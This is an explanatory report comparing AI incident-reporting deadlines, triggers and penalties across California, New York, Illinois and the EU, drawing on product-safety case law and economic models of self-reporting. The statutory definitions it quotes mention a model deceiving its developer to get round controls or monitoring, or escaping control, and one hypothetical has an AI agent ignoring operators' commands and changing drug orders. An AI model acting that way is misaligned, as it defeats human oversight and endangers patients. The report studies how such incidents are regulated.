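# Reporting deadlines as an enforcement tool in AI incident regulation

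## What AI incident-reporting laws require, and by when

An incident-reporting law requires a company to tell a public authority, within a set time, that something has gone wrong with its product. Carmakers, drug companies and holders of personal data have been subject to such laws for years. The European Union introduced incident-reporting rules for artificial intelligence (AI) in its AI Act of 2024. California followed in 2025 with a statute known as SB 53, and New York and Illinois later passed their own laws. The three state laws apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that train an AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations.

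AI incident-reporting laws each have a trigger, which is the legal definition an event must meet before a report is due. They also set the start of the clock, for instance the day the company discovered the event, and a reporting deadline, which is the time allowed between that moment and the report to the authority.

A company that misses the deadline commits a procedural violation, a breach of a duty to report, publish, keep records or follow a stated process. The state can punish the violation whether or not anyone was harmed. In a harm-based case, the authority or the plaintiff has to show that the company's conduct caused or threatened injury, loss or public danger. That can be hard with AI, since the path from a model's behaviour to an injury may run through other software and other people's choices. Comparing a report's date with its deadline looks much easier. Authorities may therefore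 enforce these laws mainly through late-reporting cases, where the charge is that a required report came late, incomplete or not at all. But harm-based cases may dominate instead, or the deadlines may hardly matter.

Most of the sums at issue are civil penalties, which a company pays to the state for breaking a law. They do not require a criminal conviction, and they do not compensate the people the company hurt. Many cases end in a consent order, a settlement in which the company accepts a penalty and ongoing duties that the regulator supervises. Part of an announced penalty may be deferred, so the company owes it only if it breaks the settlement.

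### Three tests of a "main lever"

Whether deadlines are the main lever of enforcement depends on what one counts, and three counts are useful.

One measure of how much enforcement relies on deadlines is the share of enforcement actions over AI incidents that charge a late or missing report. Another is the share of the money companies actually pay that comes from those cases, excluding the deferred part of announced penalties. The two can differ widely. If a state collected ten late-reporting penalties of $1 million each and one harm-based settlement of $200 million, late reporting would account for 91% of the cases and 5% of the money.

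The remaining test is what prompted the authority to act. A prosecutor may read about an injury in a newspaper, investigate, and end up charging the company with late reporting because that charge is the simplest to bring. The charge is then late reporting, but the injury prompted the investigation. Conversely, a report filed on time may give an authority the facts for a harm-based case, in which case the deadline helped enforcement even though no charge mentions it.

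### California

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the narrow successor to a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Its trigger is the "critical safety incident", and there are four categories of these:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model), alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results;
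- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its own developer in order to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or conduct equivalent to a serious crime, carried out without meaningful human oversight; or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

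Three of the four categories therefore require actual harm, so stealing a model's weights is not reportable by itself if nobody is hurt. According to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for the bill's September 2025 hearing, late amendments to address opponents' concerns had limited certain categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". The same concessions lowered the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for independent audits.

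The narrow trigger makes procedural cases less distinct from harm-based ones. To penalise a failure to report a loss of control, California would still have to prove at least that the loss of control caused an injury. Only the deception category gives the state a deadline that can run before anyone is hurt. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that this one clause determines whether a pre-harm event is reportable. The scope of the clause's exception for evaluations is already in question, because the incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 happened during capability testing. If few events meet the trigger, few deadlines will run, and late-reporting cases will be rare however easy they are to win.

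Under the statute, as published by the legal database Counsel Stack, a frontier developer has 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it has 24 hours to report it to an appropriate authority, such as a police or public safety agency. The office's reporting form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer that learns more after reporting may amend its report, but the section does not require it to.

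The Cal OES page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can file reports confidentially with the state's emergency office. A tip from the public could prompt the office to act by revealing an incident that a developer failed to report. Outsiders will not see the reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. From 1 January 2027, the office must publish anonymised totals every year, which will provide the first official count of how often the reporting trigger is met.

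### New York and Illinois

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment that replaced its text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Hochul had wanted to follow California closely, with a 15-day deadline and a duty to report only once an incident had definitely occurred. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislative leaders gave way on much else but won a shorter deadline that started running earlier.

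The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) adopts California's four incident categories and its 24-hour rule for imminent danger, but sets the ordinary deadline at 72 hours. That period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that support a "reasonable belief" that one has. Developers report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers.

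Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and the Springfield Business Journal described as modelled on the California and New York bills. The act also sets a 72-hour deadline, but only the reasonable-belief standard starts the clock. The word "or" in New York's sentence leaves a developer some room to argue that it may wait for its own formal determination. That argument is not available in Illinois, which may close the gap. Illinois also requires developers to send the report simultaneously to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, the only official who can sue over a late report.

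When a reporting deadline starts running can matter more than how long it is. In a hypothetical case, a hospital tells a developer on 1 March that an AI agent ignored its operators' commands and changed drug orders, injuring a patient. The hospital has since disconnected the agent. On 4 March the developer's logs make it reasonable to believe that the company had lost control of the model, and on 20 March an internal inquiry confirms it. In Illinois the report is due on 7 March. In California it is due on 19 March if the developer "discovered" the incident when it read the logs, but on 4 April if discovery means confirmation. The second reading could widen the gap between the two states' deadlines from 12 days to 28.

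New York and Illinois set the same maximum penalties, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, with the amount depending on severity. Both states require every frontier developer to report, but the penalties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of that threshold. The penalty clause adds no daily charge while a report is missing, but both states charge a large developer $1,000 for each day it is late in filing its disclosure statement, a form giving its addresses, owners and contact persons.

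Neither law's penalty clauses list causing harm as a violation, and neither law lets victims sue under it, which bears directly on the three tests. In New York, a large developer is liable if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its safety framework, fails to report an incident, or breaks its own published framework. Illinois adds the failure to hire an independent auditor. Every penalty case under these clauses will therefore allege a procedural violation. A fair count of cases has to include harm-based cases over AI incidents under other law, such as negligence or consumer protection, which both statutes leave untouched. Procedural enforcement also differs from deadline enforcement, since an attorney general could bring many cases over broken safety frameworks without ever charging a late report.

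### The European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes two separate reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, which are those put to listed sensitive uses, such as hiring, or used as safety components in regulated products. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the same companies that the American laws cover.

Article 73 requires reports of "serious incidents". Sidhu and colleagues quote the definition: an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Serious harm to one person's health is enough, even without stolen model weights or a loss of control. As in California, the definition covers only incidents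 that have caused harm, so it excludes near misses, which could have caused harm but did not.

The provider must report to the market surveillance authority (the national product-safety regulator) of the country where the incident occurred. Under Article 73, the report is due immediately once the provider has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. It is also due no later than a set number of days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, which is two days for critical infrastructure, ten for a death and 15 for other incidents. A provider that established the likely link on day three and reported on day 14 would meet the 15-day limit but arguably still be late. To prove this, an authority would have to reconstruct what the provider knew and when, which is much harder than comparing two dates.

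On the natural reading, the reporting duty in Article 73 does not bind any provider yet. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a notice that accompanied draft guidance and a draft reporting template in September 2025, gave August 2026 as the starting date. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed the rules on high-risk systems, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The consolidated *Article 113* does not list Article 73 among the postponed provisions, so formally the duty has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that make a system "high-risk", and so subject to the duty, apply only from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even after those dates, many systems will remain outside the duty, because systems already on the market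 at the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly. The exception is systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers have until August 2030 to comply.

For most providers, national law will set the penalty for breaching Article 73 of the AI Act. Article 99(4) sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the duties it lists, but Article 73 is not on the list. Article 99(1) requires national penalties to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" but sets no amount and allows mere warnings. The 2026 regulation changes this where the same company builds both a general-purpose model and the system running on it, or where the system is part of a very large online platform. In those cases, with some exceptions, the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, supervises the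 system and receives reports of serious incidents. Article 75c allows it to impose the Article 99(4) fine for breach of any applicable provision, "including those not listed" there. A late report about a hiring tool could therefore cost the tool's maker 3% of turnover if it also built the underlying model, and whatever national law provides if it did not. The AI Office can also close a case by making a company's commitments binding, which is the nearest EU equivalent of a consent order.

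The duty on general-purpose models, in Article 55(1)(c), has been in force since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine these providers since August 2026, again up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. The article requires reporting "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. Specific deadlines are in a code of practice that providers may choose to sign. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm network act legal, lists them as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Updates are due every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The five-day category includes the theft of model weights and does not mention anyone being hurt, so signatories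 have promised to report in Europe the event that SB 53's narrowed trigger leaves out. The Commission adopted a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

Since the code is voluntary, missing one of its deadlines is presumably not an offence in itself. The AI Office would have to charge the provider with undue delay under Article 55 and use the code as evidence of what a diligent provider does. That is a weaker position than a Californian prosecutor's, who can rely on a 15-day deadline set by statute, but the maximum fine is far higher in the EU, at €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover.

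### The rules side by side

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) | Article 73 (EU) | Article 55 and code of practice (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident, four categories | Same four categories | Same four categories | Serious incident involving a high-risk AI system | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk |
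| Start of the clock | Discovery | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief | Facts supporting a reasonable belief | Causal link established or likely (report immediately); outer limit runs from awareness | Awareness, or reasonable suspicion, of the model's role |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 2, 10 or 15 days by type of harm | Article: without undue delay. Code: 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
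| Required contents | Date, why the event qualifies, short statement, whether internal use was involved | Same as California | Date, why the event qualifies, short statement; the state's form adds internal use | No list in the article; Commission template (draft, September 2025) | Commission template (November 2025); updates every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour rule, a suitable authority | Office in the Department of Financial Services; 24-hour rule as in California | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; 24-hour rule as in California | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises | AI Office |
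| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; large developers only | Set by national law; €15 million or 3% of turnover where the AI Office supervises | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Position in December 2026 | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 | Starts 1 January 2027 | No effect until high-risk rules apply (December 2027, August 2028) | In force |

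In December 2026, a frontier developer has two incident-reporting duties in force, one under California law and one under Article 55 of the EU AI Act. Only the California duty has a deadline set in binding law.

### Elsewhere

Few other jurisdictions have comparable requirements. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) searched the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, for duties to report serious AI incidents. Their dataset has 27 entries for operative provisions and 78 for confirmed absences, and a single jurisdiction can have several entries. Eight of the twenty, including Canada, Switzerland and Taiwan, have no reporting duty. France and Germany have only the duties set by EU law.

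Most of the 27 provisions are incomplete. Schwab and colleagues divide a reporting duty into four linked parts: an addressee, a trigger, a period, and a consequence for not reporting. Nineteen provisions state no consequence, and only six give a definite period, the shortest being six hours in two Indian cybersecurity guidelines. Only three provisions have both a definite period and a consequence. Two of these are Article 73 and its 2026 extension to the AI Office. The third is a Brazilian resolution that gives 72 hours for reports of adverse events with generative AI in the courts, where one public body reports to another. Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty in force outside the EU for providers of AI systems to report serious incidents.

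They also argue that a duty without a stated period cannot be breached at any particular point, and so fails as a duty. This seems too strong, because a regulator can penalise "undue" delay, as the AI Office may one day have to under Article 55. But the regulator must first argue when the report was due, which removes much of the supposed ease of a late-reporting case. Their description of Article 73, by contrast, is a little generous. They count it as backed by administrative fines, but that backing is certain only where the AI Office supervises.

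Because these AI duties are few and new, they have little enforcement history of their own. The main exception is a US federal order on crashes of automated vehicles, which led to the first penalties for missed AI reporting deadlines. By contrast, India's guidelines for a national AI incident database deliberately keep reporting free of any threat of penalty, and an Indian advisory committee on AI in finance recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" in the hope that firms would disclose sooner.

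## What an authority must prove: statutes and court rulings

Most disputes over late defect reports end in settlement, so judges have rarely had to decide what an authority must prove. In *United States of America v. Spectrum Brands, Inc* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin knew of only one earlier failure-to-report case under the same consumer product law that had gone that far in court. Those two cases and one criminal trial are limited evidence, but they are the best guide to how a court might treat a late report about an AI system.

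### The elements compared

In a late-reporting case, the authority must show that the law covered the firm, that a reportable event occurred, when the reporting period began, and that no adequate report arrived in time. The usual harm-based case is a negligence suit, in which the plaintiff must show that the firm owed a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused damage.

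| Type of case | Element | Evidence that usually settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Late-reporting | Covered firm | Records of training compute and revenue |
| Late-reporting | Reportable event | Depends on the trigger: internal records, or expert evidence on cause and severity |
| Late-reporting | Start of the clock | Internal messages, logs, complaint files |
| Late-reporting | No adequate report in time | The authority's own files |
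| Harm-based | Duty | Legal argument, unsettled for many uses of AI |
| Harm-based | Breach | Internal documents on design and testing, and expert opinion on what a careful developer would have done |
| Harm-based | Causation | Expert reconstruction of the model's behaviour and of everything between it and the injury |
| Harm-based | Damage | Medical and financial records |

An authority can prove with almost no effort that it received no report. Proving when the reporting deadline began to run is harder because the authority has to obtain the evidence from the firm, but this is ordinary evidence of who knew what and when. Scientific disputes arise mostly over breach and causation, though they can also enter a late-reporting case through the definition of a reportable event.

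A state can sometimes avoid the hardest parts of a negligence suit, because consumer protection laws often let it seek penalties for unfair or deceptive conduct without proving that any particular customer lost money. The gap between the two kinds of case is narrower for an attorney general than for an injured person.

### What defect law punishes

American law on product defects gives regulators few charges to bring other than late reporting. Section 30112 of title 49 of the US Code, part of the federal vehicle safety law, forbids selling a car that fails a federal safety standard. Many dangerous defects violate no standard, and selling a car with such a defect becomes a violation only after the manufacturer has given notice of the defect or the regulator has ordered it to. Section 30118 requires the manufacturer to notify the regulator and the cars' owners, and section 30165 sets civil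 penalties for violating either section. If a carmaker unknowingly sells 100,000 cars with a weak bracket and reports the defect promptly on finding out, it has to repair the cars but owes no penalty.

The Consumer Product Safety Act follows the same pattern. Section 2068 of title 15 prohibits, among other things, selling a product that breaks a safety rule, selling one that is under recall, and failing to make the report that section 2064(b) requires. Making a defective product is not on the list. Section 2069 sets civil penalties for the listed acts, while compensation for injuries is mostly left to state law.

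SB 53 goes further, because it sets no safety standard for models. Like New York, it penalises large frontier developers for missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow their own safety frameworks. If a model helped to kill 60 people, California could use SB 53 to penalise the developer only for one of these violations. Any claim over the deaths themselves would have to come under other law.

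SB 53 can therefore be enforced only against procedural violations, as is true of the New York and Illinois laws. If every SB 53 case alleges a procedural violation, that will be because of how the legislature drafted the penalty clause, so the number of such cases will not show which charges prosecutors find easiest to prove.

A procedural charge can still be hard to prove. For instance, a developer may promise in its framework not to release a model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. To show that the developer broke this promise, the state would have to prove what the model could do, and experts would disagree about that. The penalty also depends on the severity of the violation, so evidence of harm may affect the amount.

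### When the clock starts

Under section 30118, a carmaker's duty to report begins when it "learns" of a defect and "decides in good faith" that the defect affects safety. Regulations then give the company five working days. In 1983, in a case against General Motors, a federal court in Washington rejected a literal reading of the section that would have let a company postpone its report by never reaching a decision. In practice, the test is whether the company knew or should have known of the defect, which the regulator can establish from warranty claims, crash reports and engineers' emails.

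Consumer product law is stricter. A company must report "immediately", which the regulations define as within 24 hours, once it has information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a defect in one of its products could create a substantial risk of injury to the public, even if nobody at the company has drawn that conclusion. Civil penalties require a "knowing" violation, but the U.S. Code's *Civil penalties* section counts as knowledge whatever a reasonable person exercising due care would have known.

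SB 53's reporting deadline runs from "discovering" the incident, and the statute does not mention what the developer should have known. Read narrowly, this would require California to show that someone at the company actually recognised the incident. Courts applying time limits on lawsuits have often taken "discovery" to include what a diligent person would have found, and the state would presumably argue for the same reading here. If that argument failed, a developer that rarely examined its logs would be in a better legal position than one that examined them daily.

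The EU's maximum deadlines raise a similar problem because they start when the provider becomes aware of an incident, although Article 73 also requires a report once a causal link between the AI system and the incident is reasonably likely. The "reasonable belief" standard in New York and Illinois is closer to consumer product law than the other AI reporting triggers are, so the Spectrum rulings should help prosecutors more in those states than in California.

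### The Spectrum Brands case

Spectrum Brands was responsible for about 159,000 Black & Decker coffeemakers with glass carafes whose plastic handles could break. *United States of America v. Spectrum Brands, Inc* (2016), the liability ruling from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, recounts the history. Complaints began in November 2008. By the end of May 2009, the company had 60 reports of broken handles and four of burns. Its engineers had found similar fractures in two returned carafes, and it had ordered a stronger handle while continuing to sell the old stock. By June 2010, it had 714 complaints and 35 reported injuries. It first told the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) about the problem on 3 April 2012, shortly after customers had filed a class action. By then it had about 1,600 complaints.

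The government sued in June 2015, and Spectrum contested nearly everything. It argued that the burns were minor, so there was no substantial hazard to report. It also argued that the law was unconstitutionally vague, because any product "could" create a hazard, and envelope makers would have to report paper cuts in case a customer had haemophilia. Spectrum pointed out that the CPSC had investigated two of its other coffeemakers, one of them linked to 45 burns, and had taken no action. It also said the CPSC already knew about the handles from customers.

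Judge William Conley ruled for the government without a trial on liability, finding that no reasonable jury could side with Spectrum. He answered the vagueness objection by pointing to the factors in the statute and regulations, such as the number of defective products and the severity of the risk, and told companies that were still unsure, "when in doubt, report." Congress had accepted the risk of too many reports because manufacturers could easily get the relevant information and consumers could not. The earlier investigations had not established a policy, because the official who handled one of them had relied on tests suggesting that injury was unlikely.

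The claim that the CPSC already knew failed because the agency had far fewer complaints about the handles than the company did. On 30 June 2009, the CPSC had one complaint and the company had 80. At the end of 2010, the CPSC had eight and the company had more than 1,000.

The ruling made the government's task much easier in two ways. The government did not have to prove that any of the customers' complaints were true, because it used them to show what the company had been told. It also did not have to prove that the carafes were hazardous. On the second point, Conley relied on *United States v. Mirama Enterprises*, a 2004 appeals court decision about exploding juicers, which held that a company can break the reporting duty even if its product turns out to have no defect.

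### Can a disputed trigger make lateness as hard to prove as harm?

A report is late only if the event had to be reported. If that depends on how dangerous a product was or what caused an injury, both sides will need engineers and doctors, and the authority will have to prove most of a harm-based case to win a late-reporting one. This is a serious objection to the idea that deadlines are easy to enforce.

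Spectrum is a fair test of the objection, because the parties agreed that the carafes were defective and argued mainly about whether the defect could create a substantial hazard. The objection failed. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin was able to rule on liability from the company's own complaint files and engineering records, without relying on facts from either side's experts.

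They were enough partly because the delay was so long. Conley never fixed the date when the duty arose, and thought the parties might be entitled to a jury trial on it. The court found that the company had enough information by May 2009, and that by 30 June 2010 any remaining doubt was unjustified. The company reported 21 months after the later date, so the exact start of the duty hardly mattered for liability. The start date would matter a great deal for a developer that reported on day 20 under California's 15-day rule.

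The wording of the trigger mattered even more. Consumer product law requires a report of information suggesting that a defect *could* create a hazard, while three of SB 53's four categories require actual harm. At the penalty stage in Spectrum, the government offered no admissible evidence that a handle had injured anyone, only what customers had told the company. This lowered the penalty, but the company was still liable. If the law had required actual harm, as those three SB 53 categories do, the government would have lost on the same record.

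It could have fixed that record by calling a few burned customers as witnesses. This would be harder with AI, because the state would have to show that a loss of control led to the injury, rather than a user's mistake or a fault in other software. The objection is therefore weak against consumer product law but strong against most of California's trigger.

New York and Illinois fall in between. In both states, a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred starts the reporting deadline, but the duty is still to report a critical safety incident. A developer that suspected an incident and didn't report it could argue, if none had occurred, that it had nothing to report. *Mirama* weighs against that argument, though under the statute in that case the information itself triggered the duty to report.

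### How long silence remains punishable

Federal law generally gives the government five years to sue for a civil penalty. Spectrum argued that any violation had occurred by May 2009, which would have made a suit filed in June 2015 too late. Conley held that the violation had continued until the company reported. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, affirmed the judgment in *United States v. Spectrum Brands, Inc* (Rovner, 2019). The judges differed only on the theory, according to *The Peril of the Unreported Coffee Pot* (Retail & Consumer Products Law Observer, 2019). The majority treated the failure to report as one continuous violation, while the concurrence treated it as a series of violations that each restarted the five-year period.

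Other duties can end sooner. In *United States v. Midwest Generation, LLC*, the same appeals court considered power plants operating without a permit that the law required before construction. The government argued that each day of operation was a new violation. The court said that Congress sometimes writes statutes that way but had not done so here, because the provision dealt with what a company must do before building.

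A court could read SB 53's requirement to report "within 15 days" either as a single date that the developer missed or as a duty that lasts until the developer reports. Conley's reasoning supports the lasting duty, since it would be odd for a company to escape an obligation by failing to meet it. But consumer product law has a clause that excuses a company from reporting once it knows that the CPSC is adequately informed. That clause helps show that the duty otherwise continues, and SB 53 has no equivalent.

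SB 53 sets no time limit for penalty suits, but section 340 of California's Code of Civil Procedure generally allows one year to sue for a penalty owed to the state. If the violation is complete on day 16, a developer that hides an incident for a little over a year may owe no penalty under SB 53.

### Counting violations

The maximum penalty depends on what counts as one violation. Suppose a report about a product with 10,000 units in use is due on 1 March and arrives on 30 April, 60 days late. The table applies SB 53's ceiling and two counting rules from consumer product law to this example, before adjustment for inflation. One rule counts each day as a violation and covers duties such as providing records and allowing inspections, while the other counts each product and covers unreported defects.

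| Counting rule | One day late | 60 days late | 600 days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per violation: $1 million (SB 53) | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Per day: $100,000, capped at $15 million | $100,000 | $6 million | $15 million |
| Per product: $100,000, capped at $15 million | $15 million | $15 million | $15 million |

The maximum penalty rises with the delay only when violations are counted by day. Counting by product would give a penalty of $1 billion without the cap, but the company reaches the cap at 150 units, and further delay adds nothing. The vehicle law works in much the same way. It sets a penalty of $21,000 per vehicle and a cap of $105 million, before inflation adjustments, so a manufacturer reaches the cap at 5,000 cars.

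The number of violations can vary greatly depending on what the court counts. In *Mirama*, the company wanted the court to count 23 customer complaints, but the court counted every unreported juicer, for a total of 30,000 to 40,000 offences. SB 53 has no counting rule beyond "per violation". If one loss of control injures people at 40 hospitals, the developer will say it missed one report, while California may want to count 40 incidents.

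Courts can still make the actual penalty rise with time. In the 2017 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin charged Spectrum $10, roughly its profit on a coffeemaker, for each complaint received in the first half of 2009. The rate rose to $75, the retail price, for the next six months, then doubled every half-year, reaching $2,400 in 2012. The total was $821,675, or 5.4% of the cap.

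This was a small sum for a company with $5 billion in annual sales. The statute's factors for setting a penalty include the severity of the risk and whether anyone was injured, and the court found that both favoured Spectrum. The authority did not need to prove harm to win, but its lack of proof reduced the penalty. The court also imposed $1.115 million because Spectrum had mistakenly sold 641 coffeemakers after the recall, which was more than the penalty for failing to report on the whole product line for nearly three years.

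A late-reporting case can take years if the company fights it. The litigation against Spectrum lasted almost four years from complaint to appeal ruling. The appeals court upheld an order requiring Spectrum to maintain its new compliance practices and hire an outside expert, which may have mattered more to the CPSC than the money.

### Prison for silence: the Gree executives

The same failure to report can be a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, if it is wilful as well as knowing. The first individuals convicted under this provision were Simon Chu and Charley Loh, executives and part-owners of a company that imported dehumidifiers made by Gree, a Chinese manufacturer. According to the Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report*, they knew by September 2012 of fires and of tests showing defects, and knew they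 had to report immediately, but did not do so for at least six months while sales continued. A Los Angeles jury convicted them in November 2023, and in June 2025 a judge sentenced Chu to 38 months and Loh to 40. Both have appealed, according to *Compliance Lessons From 1st-Ever Product Safety Sentences* (Grooms, Kaye and Howsare, 2025).

The jury convicted both men of failing to report and of conspiracy, but acquitted them of wire fraud, according to Audacy's *2 Southern California executives convicted in dehumidifiers scheme case*. This gives some support to the view that a failure to report is easier to prove than a broader accusation about the same conduct, although one split verdict cannot establish it. Harm was also prominent in the case, as the recall notices linked more than 450 fires to the wider group of Gree dehumidifiers. Prosecutors seem unlikely to seek prison terms over a late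 report about a harmless defect.

Gree USA pleaded guilty to the same failure and paid a $500,000 criminal fine as part of a $91 million resolution that covered three Gree companies and provided for restitution to victims. Prosecutors have no comparable charge against individuals under SB 53. Its penalty clause applies only to the developer, and only in a civil suit by the Attorney General.

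## Economic models of punishing silence

In the *Spectrum* and Gree cases, the authority had already found out that the firm had kept quiet. Economic models start earlier, when a firm is deciding how hard to look for problems or whether to report something the authority does not know. The main models concern harmful acts in general, product risks and money laundering. They leave a lot out but are still useful for working out when a penalty for silence would change what a firm does.

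### When silence costs more than reporting

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added confession to the standard economic model of law enforcement. A firm has done something harmful, and the authority can discover this only by examining the firm, which it does with probability p. If the authority catches the firm, the firm pays a sanction s. If the firm reports itself, it pays a sanction r and avoids the examination. Firms know all three numbers and care only about their average cost. A firm therefore reports when

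r ≤ p × s

If the sanction for silence is $1 million and the chance of detection is 10%, the firm reports only if reporting costs it $100,000 or less.

Self-reporting saves the authority money because it has fewer firms to examine. Suppose 20 firms out of 100 have done the harmful act, and each examination costs $50,000. Examining one firm in ten costs $500,000. If the 20 report themselves, the authority can examine one in ten of the other 80 for $400,000. Deterrence is unchanged as long as r equals p × s, because the firms that report pay what they would have expected to pay if they had stayed silent. Kaplow and Shavell show that the result also holds when harm happens by chance and firms report the harm itself, which is closer to an AI incident.

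SB 53 in effect sets r at zero, since it penalises the failure to report an incident and not the incident. On the simplest reading, any chance of detection should then be enough. But reporting has other costs. Let G be the commercial gain from silence, for instance from keeping a product on sale, and assume the firm keeps this gain even if the authority later finds out. Let L be the liability to victims and other authorities that follows once the incident is known, however it becomes known. Reporting costs the firm G + L, and silence costs it p × (s + L) on average, so the firm reports when

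G + L ≤ p × (s + L)

The table applies this extended condition to three hypothetical developers facing SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million.

| Chance of detection | Expected penalty for silence | Gain $200,000, no liability | Gain $200,000, liability $5 million | Gain $2 million, no liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| 10% | $100,000 | Silent | Silent | Silent |
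| 50% | $500,000 | Reports | Silent | Silent |
| 90% | $900,000 | Reports | Reports | Silent |
| Lowest chance at which it reports | | 20% | 87% | None |

The developer in the last column would stay silent even if detection were certain, because its gain is larger than the penalty. A gain this large is plausible. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for penalties, takes in about $1.4 million a day. If a report led it to suspend a product that earns a tenth of that, it would lose more than $1 million in revenue in eight days. Under the $10 million maximum in an earlier version of the bill, the same developer would report at a detection probability of 20%.

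The $5 million liability in the middle case shows how lawsuits over harm can work against a reporting deadline, because the more a firm might owe its victims, the more it saves if nobody finds out. Courts can reverse this by treating concealment harshly. If concealment doubled the developer's liability to $10 million, the developer would report once the chance of detection reached 47%, instead of 87%. Confidentiality also encourages reporting, and California exempts incident reports from public records requests. This protection is limited, because *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) lets the Attorney General and the emergency office pass reports to the Legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, and it leaves duties under other laws intact.

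Deadlines add a difficulty that the original model does not include. A developer that reports on day 20 has admitted missing California's 15-day deadline. If it expects the maximum penalty for that, the penalty for reporting (r) equals the penalty for silence (s), and reporting late has a higher expected cost than staying silent unless detection is certain. Kaplow and Shavell calculate the necessary discount as s × (1 − p). At a 10% chance of detection, the penalty for a late but voluntary report should therefore be at most $100,000. SB 53 allows such leniency because the penalty depends on the violation's severity, but does not guarantee it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned, suggested that reporting systems may work better when combined with safe harbours, which protect those who report from punishment.

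The probability that an AI incident will be detected, p, is largely guesswork. An injury may attract attention without anyone connecting it to a model, and a model could deceive its developer without anyone outside the company noticing. The authority may also examine a developer and fail to recognise an incident. If it examines 20% of developers and misses half of the incidents at those developers, p is 10%.

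Employees may be the most likely source of a tip. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report violations, but offers them no reward. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that financial incentives played a role in 27% of its cases, although they were rarely available. It suggests paying whistleblowers 10–30% of the resulting sanction, as two US financial regulators do. With a maximum sanction of $1 million, the reward would be at most $300,000, which may not be much to someone risking a well-paid career.

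### The incentive not to know

Kaplow and Shavell point out that some firms fail to report because they do not realise what they have done. A firm may prefer not to know. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to learn how dangerous their products are. If the law requires disclosure, a firm must tell customers whatever it learns. If disclosure is voluntary, it can publish good results and hide bad ones. Customers then treat silence as only a mildly bad sign, since a silent firm may never have tested.

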